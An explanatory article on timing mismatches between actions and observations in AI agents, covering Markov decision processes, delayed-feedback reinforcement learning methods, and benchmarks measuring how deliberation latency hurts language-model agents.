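# Timing mismatches between actions and observations in AI agents

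## What does the observe-act loop assume about time?

An AI agent is a computer system that repeatedly observes its surroundings and chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. Examples include a chess program, a robot arm with its controller, and a language model that operates a web browser. Most agents run on the observe-act loop, in which the agent receives one observation, chooses one action, and then receives the next observation. The loop comes from a branch of mathematics in which nothing happens between steps, but real surroundings can change while an agent is choosing or acting. A price can change while a language model is still working out whether to buy, and a cup can tip over while a robot's hand is still closing. Timing mismatches are differences between the order of events in the loop and the order of events in the world.

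### Markov decision processes

This section uses the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, the study of programs that learn from rewards. The textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* defines the agent as the learner and decision maker, and the environment as everything outside it. Anything the agent cannot change at will belongs to the environment, even a robot's own motors and sensors. By the same rule, the browser and the payment server that a language model works through are part of its environment.

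The state is the environment's situation at a given moment, including everything that affects what happens next. An observation is whatever part or sign of the state reaches the agent, and an action is what the agent sends back. The reward is a number that measures success. The policy is the rule the agent uses to pick an action based on what it knows.

Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, define a Markov decision process, or MDP, as a tuple (S, A, T, R):

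- S is a set of states.
- A is a set of actions.
- T is the transition function. T(s, a, s′) is the probability that the environment ends up in state s′ after the agent takes action a in state s.
- R is the reward function. R(s, a) is the reward the agent can expect at once for taking action a in state s.

The next state depends only on the present state and the action, which is the Markov property. In the usual version, the agent tries to maximize the expected sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and gives earlier rewards more weight.

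In an MDP the agent sees the state itself. A robot in an office building has no such luxury, since one corridor looks much like another. For cases like this there is the partially observable version, the POMDP, with the tuple (S, A, T, R, Ω, O). Ω is the set of possible observations, and O(s′, a, o) is the probability of observation o when action a has led to state s′. The agent carries a belief state, which is a probability for each state given everything it has done and seen so far. One step then runs in a fixed order:

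1. The agent chooses an action a on the basis of its belief.
2. The environment moves from s to s′ and yields a reward.
3. The agent receives one observation o, which depends on a and s′.
4. The agent computes a new belief from the old belief, a and o, and returns to the start.

Kaelbling and colleagues describe a robot in a row of four squares, where the third is the goal and the others look identical. The robot starts with a probability of one third on each of the other squares, and one move in ten goes the wrong way. After it moves east and doesn't observe the goal, the probabilities for squares one, two and four are 0.100, 0.450 and 0.450. After a second such move, they are 0.100, 0.164 and 0.736. The calculation doesn't include elapsed time, so the probabilities are the same whether the moves are a second or an hour apart. The discount factor also depends only on the number of steps,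 so computing for an hour before each move doesn't reduce the value of the agent's later rewards.

Steps can still vary in length. According to *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, time steps "need not refer to fixed intervals of real time", and one of the chapter's examples is a can-collecting robot whose "search" action lasts for a certain period. A designer can choose where each step begins and ends. Semi-Markov models also give each action its own duration. But the plain model cannot represent something important happening in the middle of a step and the agent responding before the step ends. Kaelbling and colleagues mention this restriction briefly when they describe an MDP as a model of an agent "interacting synchronously with a world".

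### The same loop in language-model agents

Language-model agents inherited this form nearly unchanged. In *ReAct*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) had a model alternate written reasoning with actions such as a Wikipedia search. At step t, the agent receives an observation oₜ and takes an action aₜ according to a policy π(aₜ | cₜ), where the context cₜ is the whole history (o₁, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁, oₜ). This context is a POMDP history, and the agent uses the running text in place of a belief state.

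Yao and colleagues added the thought, a piece of text that the model writes for its own later use. A thought "does not affect the external environment", so no observation follows it and only the context changes. But the model takes seconds to write the text, and the environment may change in that time, which the notation doesn't represent. The test tasks gave little reason to worry about this, because a text game waits for the player to type and Wikipedia changes slowly. Even with Wikipedia, though, Yao and colleagues found questions whose reference answers seemed outdated.

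Deployed products run the same cycle. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes it in OpenAI's coding agent Codex. The model either produces a final reply or requests a tool call, such as a shell command. The agent program runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again, perhaps hundreds of times before the final reply. Computer-use agents, which operate a desktop by mouse and keyboard, send the model a screenshot instead of command output. OpenAI's *Computer use* describes a loop that runs the model's actions in order, captures the updated screen, sends it back to the model and repeats.

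Anthropic makes the pairing of actions with observations a formatting rule. According to Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the interface rejects any request that leaves a tool call without a result, and Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* requires the result to follow its call with no other message in between. A model can still send a short batch of actions, such as click, type and screenshot, in one response. But it then chooses the later actions before seeing what the earlier ones did, so the application has to skip the rest of the batch once one action fails.

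### Four assumptions

For the loop to match the world exactly, four things have to be true:

- Choosing takes no time. The state the agent reasoned about is the state its action lands on.
- An action is over before the next observation.
- Exactly one observation follows each action, and none arrives unasked.
- Nothing changes in between. Other people and processes may alter the environment, as an opponent does in backgammon, but only inside the transition that the agent's own action sets off.

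*Engagement Process* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) proposes a model in which actions and observations are separate streams of events. The model reduces to an ordinary POMDP only under almost the same assumptions: one action at every clock tick, instantaneous actions and exactly one observation per tick.

An environment that meets these conditions is synchronous. *Reactive Reinforcement Learning in Asynchronous Environments* (Travnik, Mathewson and colleagues, 2018) defines a synchronous environment as one that stays in the same state until the agent acts and then returns its new state at once. An asynchronous environment changes without waiting for the agent. *Real-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Ramstedt and Pal, 2019) calls the synchronous case "turn-based" and points out that the agent also pauses until the next observation comes.

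The synchronous and real-time loops differ by a few lines of code. In the synchronous loop in *Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (Schneider, Schneider and colleagues, 2026), the program waits for the model to finish reasoning and then applies its action. In the paper's real-time loop, the program starts the model, waits for a fixed update interval, and checks whether an action is ready. If none is, the environment moves on with an empty action. A plain MDP doesn't need this empty action. *Enabling Realtime Reinforcement Learning at Scale with Staggered Asynchronous Inference* (2024) notes that when the environment cannot pause, someone has to define what it does if the agent hasn't chosen an action. For example, a moving car keeps rolling without a new command, while an unsent web form stays as it is.

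If the update interval is long enough, the model always finishes in time, and the real-time loop becomes the synchronous one. So whether an environment counts as synchronous depends partly on the agent. The relevant quantity is time pressure, which is how fast the environment changes relative to how fast the agent computes.

### A ticket purchase, second by second

Suppose a user asks an assistant to buy a train ticket if it costs less than 50 euros. The page shows 46 euros at first and 58 euros a few seconds later.

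| Second | What happens | The mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The assistant takes a screenshot that shows 46 euros | None yet |
| 0 to 8 | The model reasons about whether to buy | Deliberation latency: choosing takes time |
| 5 | The price rises to 58 euros | The environment changes with no action from the agent |
| 8 | The assistant clicks "buy" | Stale observation: the screenshot no longer matches the page |
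| 8 to 20 | The payment goes through the bank | Persistent action: the purchase keeps running after the click. It is also a pending action, because the agent has not yet seen the result |
| 12 | The user writes "stop" | An observation arrives that answers no action, and it calls for an interruption |
| 20 | The confirmation arrives | Delayed feedback: the agent could have acted again long before |

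The loop's record shows no errors. It contains a screenshot with a price under 50 euros, a click, a confirmation, and finally the word "stop". Each step follows correctly from the one before, yet the user has paid 58 euros for a ticket they had called off. Better reasoning at second 8 would not have helped, because the purchase was correct based on the screenshot, and longer reasoning would only have given the price more time to change.

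How much of this the loop can catch depends on where the designer ends the action. If "buy" is a single tool that returns when the payment clears, Anthropic's ordering rule prevents the model from reading "stop" before second 20, unless the application closes the call early with a provisional result. If the action is only a mouse click, the application can return "OK" immediately and pass on the user's message soon after second 12, when there may still be time to cancel the payment. But the history then shows the click as finished while the payment is still pending, and the model has to keep track of the payment itself. Developers already handle smaller timing mismatches manually. Anthropic suggests pausing after a click so that the interface can update, for half a second in its sample code, and the model can also request a wait of up to 300 seconds.

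### Where the assumptions hold, and where they fail

Board games fit the loop best. Travnik and colleagues observe that reaction time does not affect the outcome of a chess game. A tournament clock would change that. Schneider and colleagues count coding and most computer use among the tasks that suit the synchronous setup, because files and most programs stay as they are until someone changes them.

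The loop's assumptions about time don't always hold, even in coding. Li and colleagues describe a common design in which a coding agent leaves a long shell command running in the background and checks on it at intervals (polling). A tool server can also announce in mid-conversation that its list of tools has changed, and Bolin warns that if the system acts on the announcement, it may lose computation it had saved from earlier queries. For desktop work, Anthropic lists latency as a limitation and recommends tasks where speed is not critical, such as background research and software testing, which in effect means tasks for which the assumptions are close to true.

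Researchers have often set up tasks so that the assumptions hold. They can pause a simulated environment while the agent selects an action, or make sure that selection takes negligible time. Ramstedt and Pal call these methods "tricks". The classic cart-pole task, in which an agent balances a pole on a moving cart, used time steps short enough that the pole could not fall past the point of recovery between two actions.

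Outside the simulator, an agent can rarely pause its environment while it decides what to do. Mila's *Real-time Reinforcement Learning*, a summary of two papers from the Montreal research institute, gives the example of a team of robot cooks whose omelet burns if they act too slowly. Travnik and colleagues tested a simpler kitchen problem with a real robot arm and real eggs. The standard learning algorithm SARSA observes, chooses its next action, updates what it has learned, and only then acts. The researchers wrote a variant that acts before it updates. The two performed alike on a synchronous version of a small navigation task, as the theory predicts.

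Then they set the arm moving towards an egg, and the agent had to stop it when a person pressed a button. Each cycle included an extra 50 milliseconds of delay to imitate a larger learning update. In 80 attempts per method, the variant failed to stop about as often as a hard-wired control, while standard SARSA failed more than four times as often. Only four people took part, so the exact ratio is unreliable, but the variant and standard SARSA differed only in the order of their steps, which makes no difference to performance in a synchronous environment.

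### Delay in choosing, in executing and in observing

These examples mix three delays that have different causes.

- **Delay in choosing** runs from the moment the agent receives an observation to the moment it has chosen an action. It is the deliberation latency, and in the ticket case it lasts from second 0 to second 8.
- **Delay in executing** runs from the choice until the action has taken effect. The payment takes 12 seconds.
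- **Delay in observing** runs from a change in the environment until the agent receives news of it. If the tool returns only when the payment clears, the user's "stop" reaches the model 8 seconds late, and the new price reaches it at least 15 seconds late.

The robot arm shows two of them in one machine. Standard SARSA chose to stop, then ran its learning update before acting, so the update delayed execution. The variant removed that delay, but in a separate test without the egg, its median reaction time was still about half the added learning time. The remaining delay was in observing, because the signal came, on average, halfway through an update and the agent did not look again until the update was over.

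The time an agent spends choosing an action and a delay outside the agent can be mathematically equivalent. Ramstedt and Pal show that an agent that needs exactly one time step to choose faces the same problem as one that chooses instantly but has a constant delay of one step. Either agent can plan properly if it works from an augmented state, which combines the last state it saw with the actions it has already issued. The two models still have separate names because one describes delays outside the agent and the other describes the agent's own computing time. This difference matters to a designer because a smaller model or a shorter chain of reasoning cuts the time spent choosing but doesn't make a bank clear a payment faster.

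## What does a delay do to a decision problem?

Under a delay, an agent sees an old state of its environment, and some of what has changed since then is its own doing. Suppose an agent has to keep a number x at zero, and at each step it chooses a correction a:

x(t+1) = x(t) + a(t)

If the agent sees x at once, the rule "a = minus x" brings x back to zero in one step. Suppose instead that each value of x arrives one step late, and that something pushes x from 0 to 1 just before step 0. The table compares two rules for this case. The simple rule sets a to minus the last x seen. The other rule adds the pending action, whose result the agent hasn't seen yet, to the last x seen, and sets a to minus the sum.

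| Step | Simple rule: x | Last x seen | Correction | Counting the pending action: x | Last x seen + pending action | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 + 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 + 0 | −1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 − 1 | 0 |
| 3 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 + 0 | 0 |
| 4 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 + 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 + 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 + 0 | 0 |
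| 7 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 + 0 | 0 |

Under the simple rule, x runs 1, 1, 0, −1, −1, 0, 1, 1, repeating this cycle forever. The error happens at step 2, when the correction from step 1 has already brought x to zero but the agent still sees the old value of 1 and corrects it again. With a delay of two steps, the same rule gives 1, 1, 1, 0, −1, −2, −2, −1, 1, 3, 4, and the swings keep growing. The agent that counts its pending action settles after one correction.

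Both agents observe 1 at steps 1 and 2, but the right correction is −1 at step 1 and 0 at step 2. No rule based only on the latest observation can produce both. This conflict can't arise in an ordinary MDP, because the latest observation is the present state, which is all the agent needs to choose an action. Once actions are pending, the latest observation is no longer enough to make that choice.

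### The augmented state

The remedy is to put the pending actions into the state. Walsh, Nouri and colleagues (2007), in *Planning and Learning in Environments with Delayed Feedback*, define a constant-delay MDP as an ordinary MDP plus one whole number, the count of steps between the moment the environment enters a state and the moment the agent observes it. Call that number d. The augmented state at step t is the last observed state together with the d actions since:

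( s(t−d), a(t−d), …, a(t−1) )

When the agent chooses a new action a(t), three things happen to this list:

1. The oldest pending action, a(t−d), takes the old state s(t−d) to a next state s(t−d+1), with the probability that the original transition function T gives.
2. The agent observes s(t−d+1), which replaces s(t−d) at the front.
3. The action a(t−d) drops off the list, and a(t) joins the end.

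Each of these depends only on the present list and the new action, so the Markov property holds again. Longer memory wouldn't help, because the original environment was Markov and earlier history adds no information about the future once the agent knows s(t−d). In the example, "saw 1, nothing pending" and "saw 1, −1 pending" are now different states, each with its own correct action.

The agent can also compute a belief about the present state by starting from s(t−d) and applying T once for each pending action. After d steps, the agent always learns exactly which state it was in, whereas in a general POMDP it may never find out.

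A delayed problem therefore becomes an ordinary MDP with more states, and any standard algorithm can run on it. No agent can do better under that delay than the best policy for the larger MDP. In *Delays in Reinforcement Learning*, a dissertation that surveys the field, Liotet (2023) traces the approach to 1972 and credits Bertsekas (1987) with the proof for late actions and Altman and Nain (1992) with the proof for late observations. Researchers still start from this construction. For example, *Delayed homomorphic reinforcement learning for environments with delayed feedback* (2026) uses it as a baseline.

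### Late observations and late actions

If actions are delayed instead of observations, the agent sees s(t) immediately, but each action takes effect d steps after the agent chooses it. At step t, d earlier actions are still queued, and the new action will take effect in s(t+d). With delayed observations, the agent knows s(t−d), and its new action takes effect in s(t). In both cases, the agent knows the state d steps before the one its new action will affect, and it knows the d actions that take effect in between.

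The two delays also add up. An observation delay of two steps and an action delay of three create the same decision problem as a delay of five steps in either place. Liotet attributes the proof to Katsikopoulos and Engelbrecht (2003). A designer therefore only needs to measure the round-trip delay, as long as it is constant.

Liotet also describes some complications:

- **Rewards can leak information.** If observations come late but rewards come on time, each reward is a clue about the present state. With late actions there is no such clue, because the agent already sees the present state.
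- **Something has to fill the first d steps.** In Liotet's example the reward is the agent's speed and the only action is to accelerate. A delayed agent takes over a vehicle that is already moving, so it can score higher than an agent without a delay. Comparisons between delays can go wrong for this reason alone.
- **Choosing may take longer than a step.** The agent then has to begin its next choice before it has finished the previous one, and the list of pending actions has a hole in it. Liotet assumes that choosing always fits within a step, and suggests holding each action for several steps where it doesn't.

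The last assumption is a demanding one for large models, whose deliberation latency can cover many steps of a fast environment.

### What the larger state costs

With a delay of d, the number of augmented states is the number of original states multiplied by Aᵈ, where A is the number of actions. For 100 states and 4 actions, a delay of 5 gives 100 × 4⁵ = 102,400 augmented states, and a delay of 10 gives about 105 million. Walsh and colleagues could not run their augmented learners beyond a delay of 5. In a maze task in *Acting in Delayed Environments with Non-Stationary Markov Policies* by Derman, Dalal and Mannor (2021), the table of values no longer fit in the computer's memory at delays above 15.

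A neural network doesn't need such a table because it can take the pending actions as a few extra inputs, but it still has to learn what their combinations mean. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for Control Systems with Time Delays* (2026) warns that learning gets less efficient as the history grows, and describes newer methods that compress the history into a shorter representation.

A cleverer conversion to an ordinary MDP can't always avoid this growth. Walsh and colleagues constructed delayed problems for which the number of states in even the smallest equivalent MDP grows exponentially with the delay. They also proved that planning under a constant delay is NP-hard, which means that a fast general method for it would also give fast methods for many other problems widely thought to have none.

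The decision problem in the proof is whether, given a finite MDP, a constant delay, a starting point and a threshold θ, any policy reaches an expected discounted reward of at least θ. The argument uses a task that lasts d steps under a delay of d. The agent receives nothing useful before the task ends, so it has to choose its whole sequence of actions blind. Computer scientists already knew that deciding whether a good enough blind sequence exists is NP-complete.

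The result covers less than it may seem to:

- The delay is part of the input and may grow with the problem (Walsh and colleagues require only that a polynomial in the size of the MDP bounds it). If the delay is fixed at, say, three steps, the augmented MDP grows only polynomially with the numbers of states and actions, and standard planning methods handle it in polynomial time.
- It is about the worst case. When every action has a certain outcome, Walsh and colleagues solve the problem exactly in polynomial time.
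- It is about computing a policy from a known model, and not about how much experience an agent needs to learn the model.

*Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Impaired Observability* (Chen, Meng and colleagues, 2023) later proved a bound on regret that also covers random delays. Regret here is the total reward an agent loses while learning, compared with the best policy that faces the same delay. Naive learning on the augmented states would make regret grow exponentially. The paper's algorithm avoids this by estimating only the one-step transitions of the original MDP and the distribution of delays, and computing the rest from them. Its regret grows with the square root of the product of the numbers of original states and actions, and polynomially with the maximum delay. The algorithm still has to plan on the augmented states, so its computation grows exponentially even though the data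 it needs does not.

### What even a perfect planner loses

Even a perfect policy on the augmented state usually does worse than a perfect policy without a delay. The exception is an environment with no randomness, where the agent can calculate the present state exactly.

Derman and colleagues give a two-state example. At each step the environment switches to the other state with probability p, where p is at least one half, whatever the agent does. The agent earns 1 if its action matches the state in which the action lands. With a delay of d, the best guess is right with probability

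(1 + (2p − 1)ᵈ) / 2

If p is 0.9, the agent is right 90% of the time at a delay of one step, 66% at five steps, and barely more than half the time at 25. If p is 1, the delay has no effect on accuracy. If p is 0.5, a single step of delay is enough to make the agent right only half the time.

Liotet proved that lengthening a delay can't raise the best attainable return. The return can fall abruptly as the delay grows. Chen and colleagues built a task in which the state stays fixed for a while and then changes at random, and the agent can receive a reward at only one moment. With a delay of d, the agent learns what it needs just in time and loses nothing, but with a delay of d + 1, it has to guess and is wrong half the time. Testing an agent at one delay is therefore weak evidence of how well it would perform at a slightly longer one.

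### Cheaper methods and what they give up

The simplest way to avoid the large state is to wait. The agent acts, does nothing until the result arrives, and then acts again as if there were no delay. This is roughly how an ordinary tool-calling loop works. Waiting takes time, and it only works if doing nothing is safe. Walsh and colleagues give the example of Mountain Car, a standard test in which a car on a slope is rarely at a standstill, so it usually keeps moving while the agent waits.

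A memoryless policy acts on the last observed state and ignores the pending actions. This can work acceptably if the environment changes little during the delay. In the overcorrection example, if the agent corrects by only half of the x it saw, x goes 1, 1, 0.5, 0, −0.25, −0.25 and slowly settles, overshooting repeatedly. Memoryless learning can still take the delay into account during training. Liotet describes dSARSA, a 2010 variant of SARSA that credits each reward to the action that was in effect, and reports that it does well in practice. But the policy still chooses actions from the last observed state alone, even when different pending actions call for different choices.

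With prediction, the agent remembers its pending actions and uses them to estimate the state before choosing its next action. Walsh and colleagues' Model Based Simulation starts from the last observed state, applies the most likely outcome of each pending action in turn, and then looks up the best action for the predicted state in a policy made for the problem without delay. The policy only has to cover the original states. Some robot controllers similarly predict the state in which a new movement will begin.

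Prediction ignores uncertainty about the outcomes of actions. Walsh and colleagues show that if the most likely outcome of every action has a probability of at least 1 − δ, the resulting error in value is at most γδR/(1−γ)², where R is the largest reward. With δ = 0.01, γ = 0.9 and R = 1, the error is at most 0.9 out of a possible 10. With γ = 0.99, the bound is 99 out of a possible 100, which guarantees almost nothing.

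A single predicted state can also be badly wrong. Derman and colleagues describe a random walk with momentum, which by the end of a long delay has drifted far to the left or right. A forecast in the middle is therefore a position the walk almost never occupies. Some methods avoid this problem by giving the policy an encoding of the whole belief.

A different approach is to copy an expert. In *Delayed Reinforcement Learning by Imitation*, Liotet, Maran and colleagues (2022) train an expert policy without delay, then train a second policy to reproduce the expert's actions from the augmented state. The learner doesn't have to model the environment explicitly, but the expert has to be trained in an environment without delay, which is usually a simulator. The learner also averages over what the expert would do in each possible present state, and in some problems that average isn't the best action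 under uncertainty.

### Can the clock replace the pending actions?

Derman and colleagues make the stronger claim that an agent under a delay can act optimally without the augmented state. It can use a non-stationary Markov policy, which is a rule that depends only on the latest observed state but may change from one step to the next.

The theorem behind this claim seems too weak to support it. For any policy that uses the full history, Derman and colleagues construct a non-stationary Markov policy under which each action is executed d steps after each observed state just as often. But the reward depends on the state in which the action takes effect, and that state also depends on the actions in between. If random pushes keep hitting x in the overcorrection example, an agent can't work out the pending correction from the last x seen and the step number. An agent that remembers its last correction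 can then do better than any non-stationary Markov policy.

This doesn't undermine their algorithm, Delayed-Q, because it uses the queue of pending actions. It applies a learned one-step model once for each pending action and then chooses an action for the predicted state, so in practice it is a prediction method. Derman and colleagues count it as non-stationary because it can choose a different action when the same state comes up again with a different queue.

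The experiments compared Delayed-Q with an augmented learner and with one that ignored the delay, on mazes, two balancing and swinging tasks, and eight Atari video games, at delays of up to 25 steps. Delayed-Q did best in 39 of 42 experiments. On a noisy version of the cart-pole task, the learner that ignored the delay failed badly at five steps, while the augmented learner did moderately well up to 15. Replacing the learned model with a perfect one on the same task suggested that reward could rise by 20 to 30%. The Atari results are less informative about deployment because the simulator itself supplied the predictions.

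### One step to choose an action

Ramstedt and Pal's real-time agent, which takes exactly one time step to choose an action, is the special case d = 1. While it computes, the environment keeps changing under the previous action, so the augmented state contains only the observed state and that action. If the agent finishes early, it holds the new action until the next observation. If it needs more than one step, it has to split the computation into stages or run several computations staggered in time.

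Ramstedt and Pal tested Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), a widely used learning algorithm for continuous control, on simulated walking and running bodies. It performed worse in the real-time versions of the tasks, even though it received the full augmented state. They attribute this to how SAC learns an action's value. In the real-time versions, a newly chosen action affects neither the current reward nor the next physical state, because the previous action is still in force. SAC has to learn this from data, and needs two updates instead of one.

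But the designer knows in advance that the action chosen at one time step takes effect at the next. Ramstedt and Pal built this knowledge into a new algorithm, Real-Time Actor-Critic (RTAC), which learned faster and reached higher returns than SAC in the real-time setting. In four of six environments, it even beat SAC running without the real-time constraint. Ramstedt and Pal suspect that this gain comes from merging two neural networks that SAC keeps separate, so the result doesn't show that the delay was harmless.

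Leaving out the pending action hurts performance far more. In the simplest task in *Reinforcement Learning with Random Delays* (Ramstedt, Bouteiller and colleagues, 2020), actions were delayed by one step. SAC's results were close to random when its input was only the latest observation, but it learned the task when the input also included the pending action.

This was a single task, included as an illustration, and other environments are more forgiving. In Derman and colleagues' Atari tests, the learner that ignored the delay did only slightly worse than the others with a delay of five steps. A step has no fixed size, and a falling body can change more in one step than a game screen does in five. The effect of a one-step delay can therefore range from trivial to ruinous, depending on the time pressure.

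### Delays that vary

Real delays are seldom constant. Ramstedt, Bouteiller and colleagues recorded WiFi delays between a computer and a flying robot. Most were much shorter than the longest, which reached one second. When delays vary, a later message can overtake an earlier one, and the agent can no longer determine which of its recent actions have taken effect. Their augmented state therefore holds the last observation, the last K actions, and the current observation and action delays, where K is the longest total delay the system accepts. Time stamps on the messages supply the two delay values. Their WiFi experiment used 20-millisecond steps. Newer messages nearly always superseded those that took longer than 80 milliseconds, so the list of past actions could stay short.

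Their algorithm, Delay-Correcting Actor-Critic (DCAC), takes advantage of the fact that an action still on its way can't have influenced the observations recorded so far. The training program can therefore go back to an old record, replace those actions with the ones the current policy would choose, and treat the record as fresh experience. DCAC clearly beat SAC at a constant delay of five steps, with both using the same augmented state. It was also ahead under the WiFi delays, although every method failed on Ant, a simulated four-legged body.

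Later work relaxed other assumptions. *Tree Search-Based Policy Optimization under Stochastic Execution Delay* (2024) extends Derman and colleagues' approach to handle random action delays, but assumes that the agent sees each delay value as it occurs. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning under Random Observation Delays* (2025) studies observations that arrive out of order and reveal only part of the state, a combination that earlier learning methods had not addressed.

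An agent often can't know how long an action will be delayed when it chooses the action because, for example, the network may delay the message after it is sent. The usual safe solution is a buffer that holds every action until the longest possible delay has passed. This makes the delay constant, so the augmented state works again, but every action then has the longest possible delay.

*Adaptive Reinforcement Learning for Unobservable Random Delays* (Wikman, Proutiere and Broman, 2026) avoids the worst-case wait by having the agent prepare for several delays at once. A small program called the interaction layer sits next to the robot or other controlled system and stamps each observation with the time. The agent replies with a table of actions, in which each row is a plan for one possible arrival time. The layer picks the row that matches the actual arrival time and takes one action from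 it per step until a newer message arrives. For example, if the agent's reply to the observation from step 17 arrives at step 20, the layer uses the third row. If no newer message has arrived by step 22, it takes the third action in that row. The layer needs only its own clock, and it discards messages that arrive out of order or too late.

The problem remains a POMDP because the agent doesn't know which of its earlier messages are still in transit, and so doesn't know which actions will run before the new one arrives. The learning algorithm, Actor-Critic with Delay Adaptation (ACDA), guesses those actions. When it plans for a delay of three steps, it assumes that its previous messages also took three. The guess is good if delays change slowly and poor during a sudden spike.

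Wikman and colleagues tested ACDA on five simulated bodies, using three artificial delay patterns and two recorded from WiFi in a university library and an office. They added 5% noise to the actions because a delay need not lower the return in a fully predictable simulator. ACDA had the highest average return in every combination of body and delay pattern except the Ant body under a pattern modelled on a network queue, where BPQL, a constant-delay method, was slightly ahead. For the humanoid body under the library delays, ACDA scored about 5,600 and the next best method about 2,900.

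In that comparison, the constant-delay methods had to assume the worst-case delay. When Wikman and colleagues let them assume shorter delays that held most, but not all, of the time, ACDA was best in 15 of the 25 combinations. A fixed guess can therefore compete with the adaptive design, but someone has to find the right guess for each system, and in some tests guessing low made the constant-delay methods perform worse or led to unexpected behaviour.

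## How much does an agent lose when the world moves while it thinks?

A language model often gives better answers if it reasons for longer, so deliberation delay, unlike network delay, is partly a choice. Researchers measure how much performance the agent loses to this delay by running it twice, once with the world paused while the model thinks and once with the world running.

### Deadlines on a simulated phone

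*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) tests language-model agents on a simulated smartphone with twelve apps, including email, a calendar, a shop and a cab service. Its Time category has 160 tasks with deadlines. In one task, the agent must message the colleagues its user is meeting that day to ask who will order the cab, then order one itself if nobody replies within three minutes. In another, it must buy red running shoes as soon as they become available in size 6 for under $100.

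The tasks run on a platform called Agents Research Environments (ARE), which keeps a simulated clock and a queue of scheduled events, such as a colleague's reply. The agent follows the same loop as ReAct, with one tool call per step:

1. The program adds any waiting notifications to the model's context.
2. The model writes a thought and a tool call. The clock moves forward by the time this took, and any events that fall due in that time happen.
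3. The tool runs, and the next step begins.

If a reply arrives while the model is writing, the model sees it only at the next step. Server outages and rate limits could distort the timing, so Froger and colleagues can pause the simulation while the model generates a response, then advance the clock by the generation time. If the agent calls a "wait" tool, the clock jumps from event to event, so three simulated minutes pass quickly.

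Gaia2's clock seems accurate enough. *SCLATE* (2026), a paper on another platform for testing agents, ran 25 Time tasks and 25 tasks from another category on the original Gaia2 software. The median event arrived within 0.9 seconds of its scheduled time, and all events arrived within 2 seconds.

A program scores each run by comparing every action that changes something against a reference solution written by a human annotator. If the reference action comes Δt seconds after the event it depends on, the agent's action must come between Δt − 5 and Δt + 25 seconds after that event. Annotators enter "immediately" as a delay of 2 seconds, which gives the agent 27 seconds to buy the shoes. That can be tight, because the agent may need several steps to find the product and check out, and each step requires another call to the model. One late, missing or extra action fails the whole task.

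Froger and colleagues also ran the Time tasks in an "instant" mode, in which generating text takes no simulated time. GPT-5's score at its high reasoning setting rose from 0.0% to 34.4%, and Claude 4 Sonnet's rose from 8.1% to 26.7%. Every model improved, but the weaker ones gained little because the tasks were too hard for them even without the delay.

More reasoning helped GPT-5 on tasks without deadlines but hurt it on tasks with them. As its reasoning setting increased from minimal to low to high, its score on Execution, a category of tasks with long chains of actions, rose from 31.9% to 52.7% to 69.2%. Its score on Time, the category with deadlines, fell from 5.2% to 2.3% to 0.0%. Each Time score comes from 480 runs, so these percentages represent only about 25, 11 and 0 successes.

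Reasoning doesn't always make an agent slower overall. Claude 4 Sonnet scored about the same on Time with thinking mode on (8.5%) and off (8.1%). The thinking version wrote more at each step but needed fewer steps.

Generation time explains only some of the failures. GPT-5 (high) still failed about two thirds of the Time tasks in instant mode. Some tasks need several actions within a narrow window, so Froger and colleagues tested whether the limit of one tool call per step was causing failures. When they let three models make several calls at once, no Time score moved by more than 1.5 percentage points. GPT-5 (low) finished more than 200 seconds sooner on average, but its score fell from 2.3% to 1.0%. The researchers conclude that the remaining problem lies mostly in the models' planning.

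The models in these tests date from 2025. Researchers still use the benchmark, and *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (2026) includes Time tasks in its evaluation. A test in a shooting game directly compares how 2026 models perform in a paused and a running world.

### A game that doesn't wait

For *ROAR*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built a game in which characters collect coins, dodge gun turrets and shoot at each other in an arena. The game and each agent run in separate threads, so neither has to wait for the other. The game writes each new observation to an observation buffer, replacing the old one. The agent reads the latest observation, chooses an action, writes it to an action buffer and reads again.

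The game advances at a fixed interval. At each step, it removes the action from the buffer and carries it out. If the buffer is empty, the character does nothing for that step. Wang and colleagues used intervals of 250 milliseconds, roughly a human's simple reaction time, and 40 milliseconds, a common rate in robotics. They compared both with a turn-based version, in which the game waits for every agent.

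The table gives scores out of 1 on the single-agent level. The models had their thinking modes switched off. The last row shows the score of a simple program that follows fixed rules.

| Player | Median time per decision | Game waits | Step every 250 ms | Step every 40 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1 Pro | 3.24 s | 0.93 | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.46 s | 0.38 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.86 s | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
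| Gemma-4 31B | 0.30 s | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| Qwen-3.5 27B | 0.21 s | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.15 |
| Qwen-3.5 9B | 0.10 s | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Gemma-4 E4B | 0.06 s | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Rule-based bot | almost 0 s | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.37 |

When the game waits for each move, Gemini-3.1 Pro is far ahead. When the game advances a step every 250 milliseconds, it falls behind two smaller models and the bot. It acts about once in 13 steps at that speed, and about once in 80 at 40 milliseconds per step. Across all levels, its shots hit 82% of the time in the turn-based game and 23% at the faster speed, because targets had often moved by the time it fired. Speed alone isn't enough, since the two smallest models are the quickest but score almost nothing in real time.

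These models differ in more than speed, so Wang and colleagues also slowed down a single model, Qwen-3.5 27B. They ran it on their own hardware with a 250-millisecond step and held back each answer for a set time. Its average score over the four levels fell from 0.33 with no added delay to 0.29 with 0.25 seconds, 0.18 with 1 second and 0.12 with 3 seconds. The share of steps with a fresh action fell from 74% to 8%. Since the model stayed the same, the added delay caused the loss.

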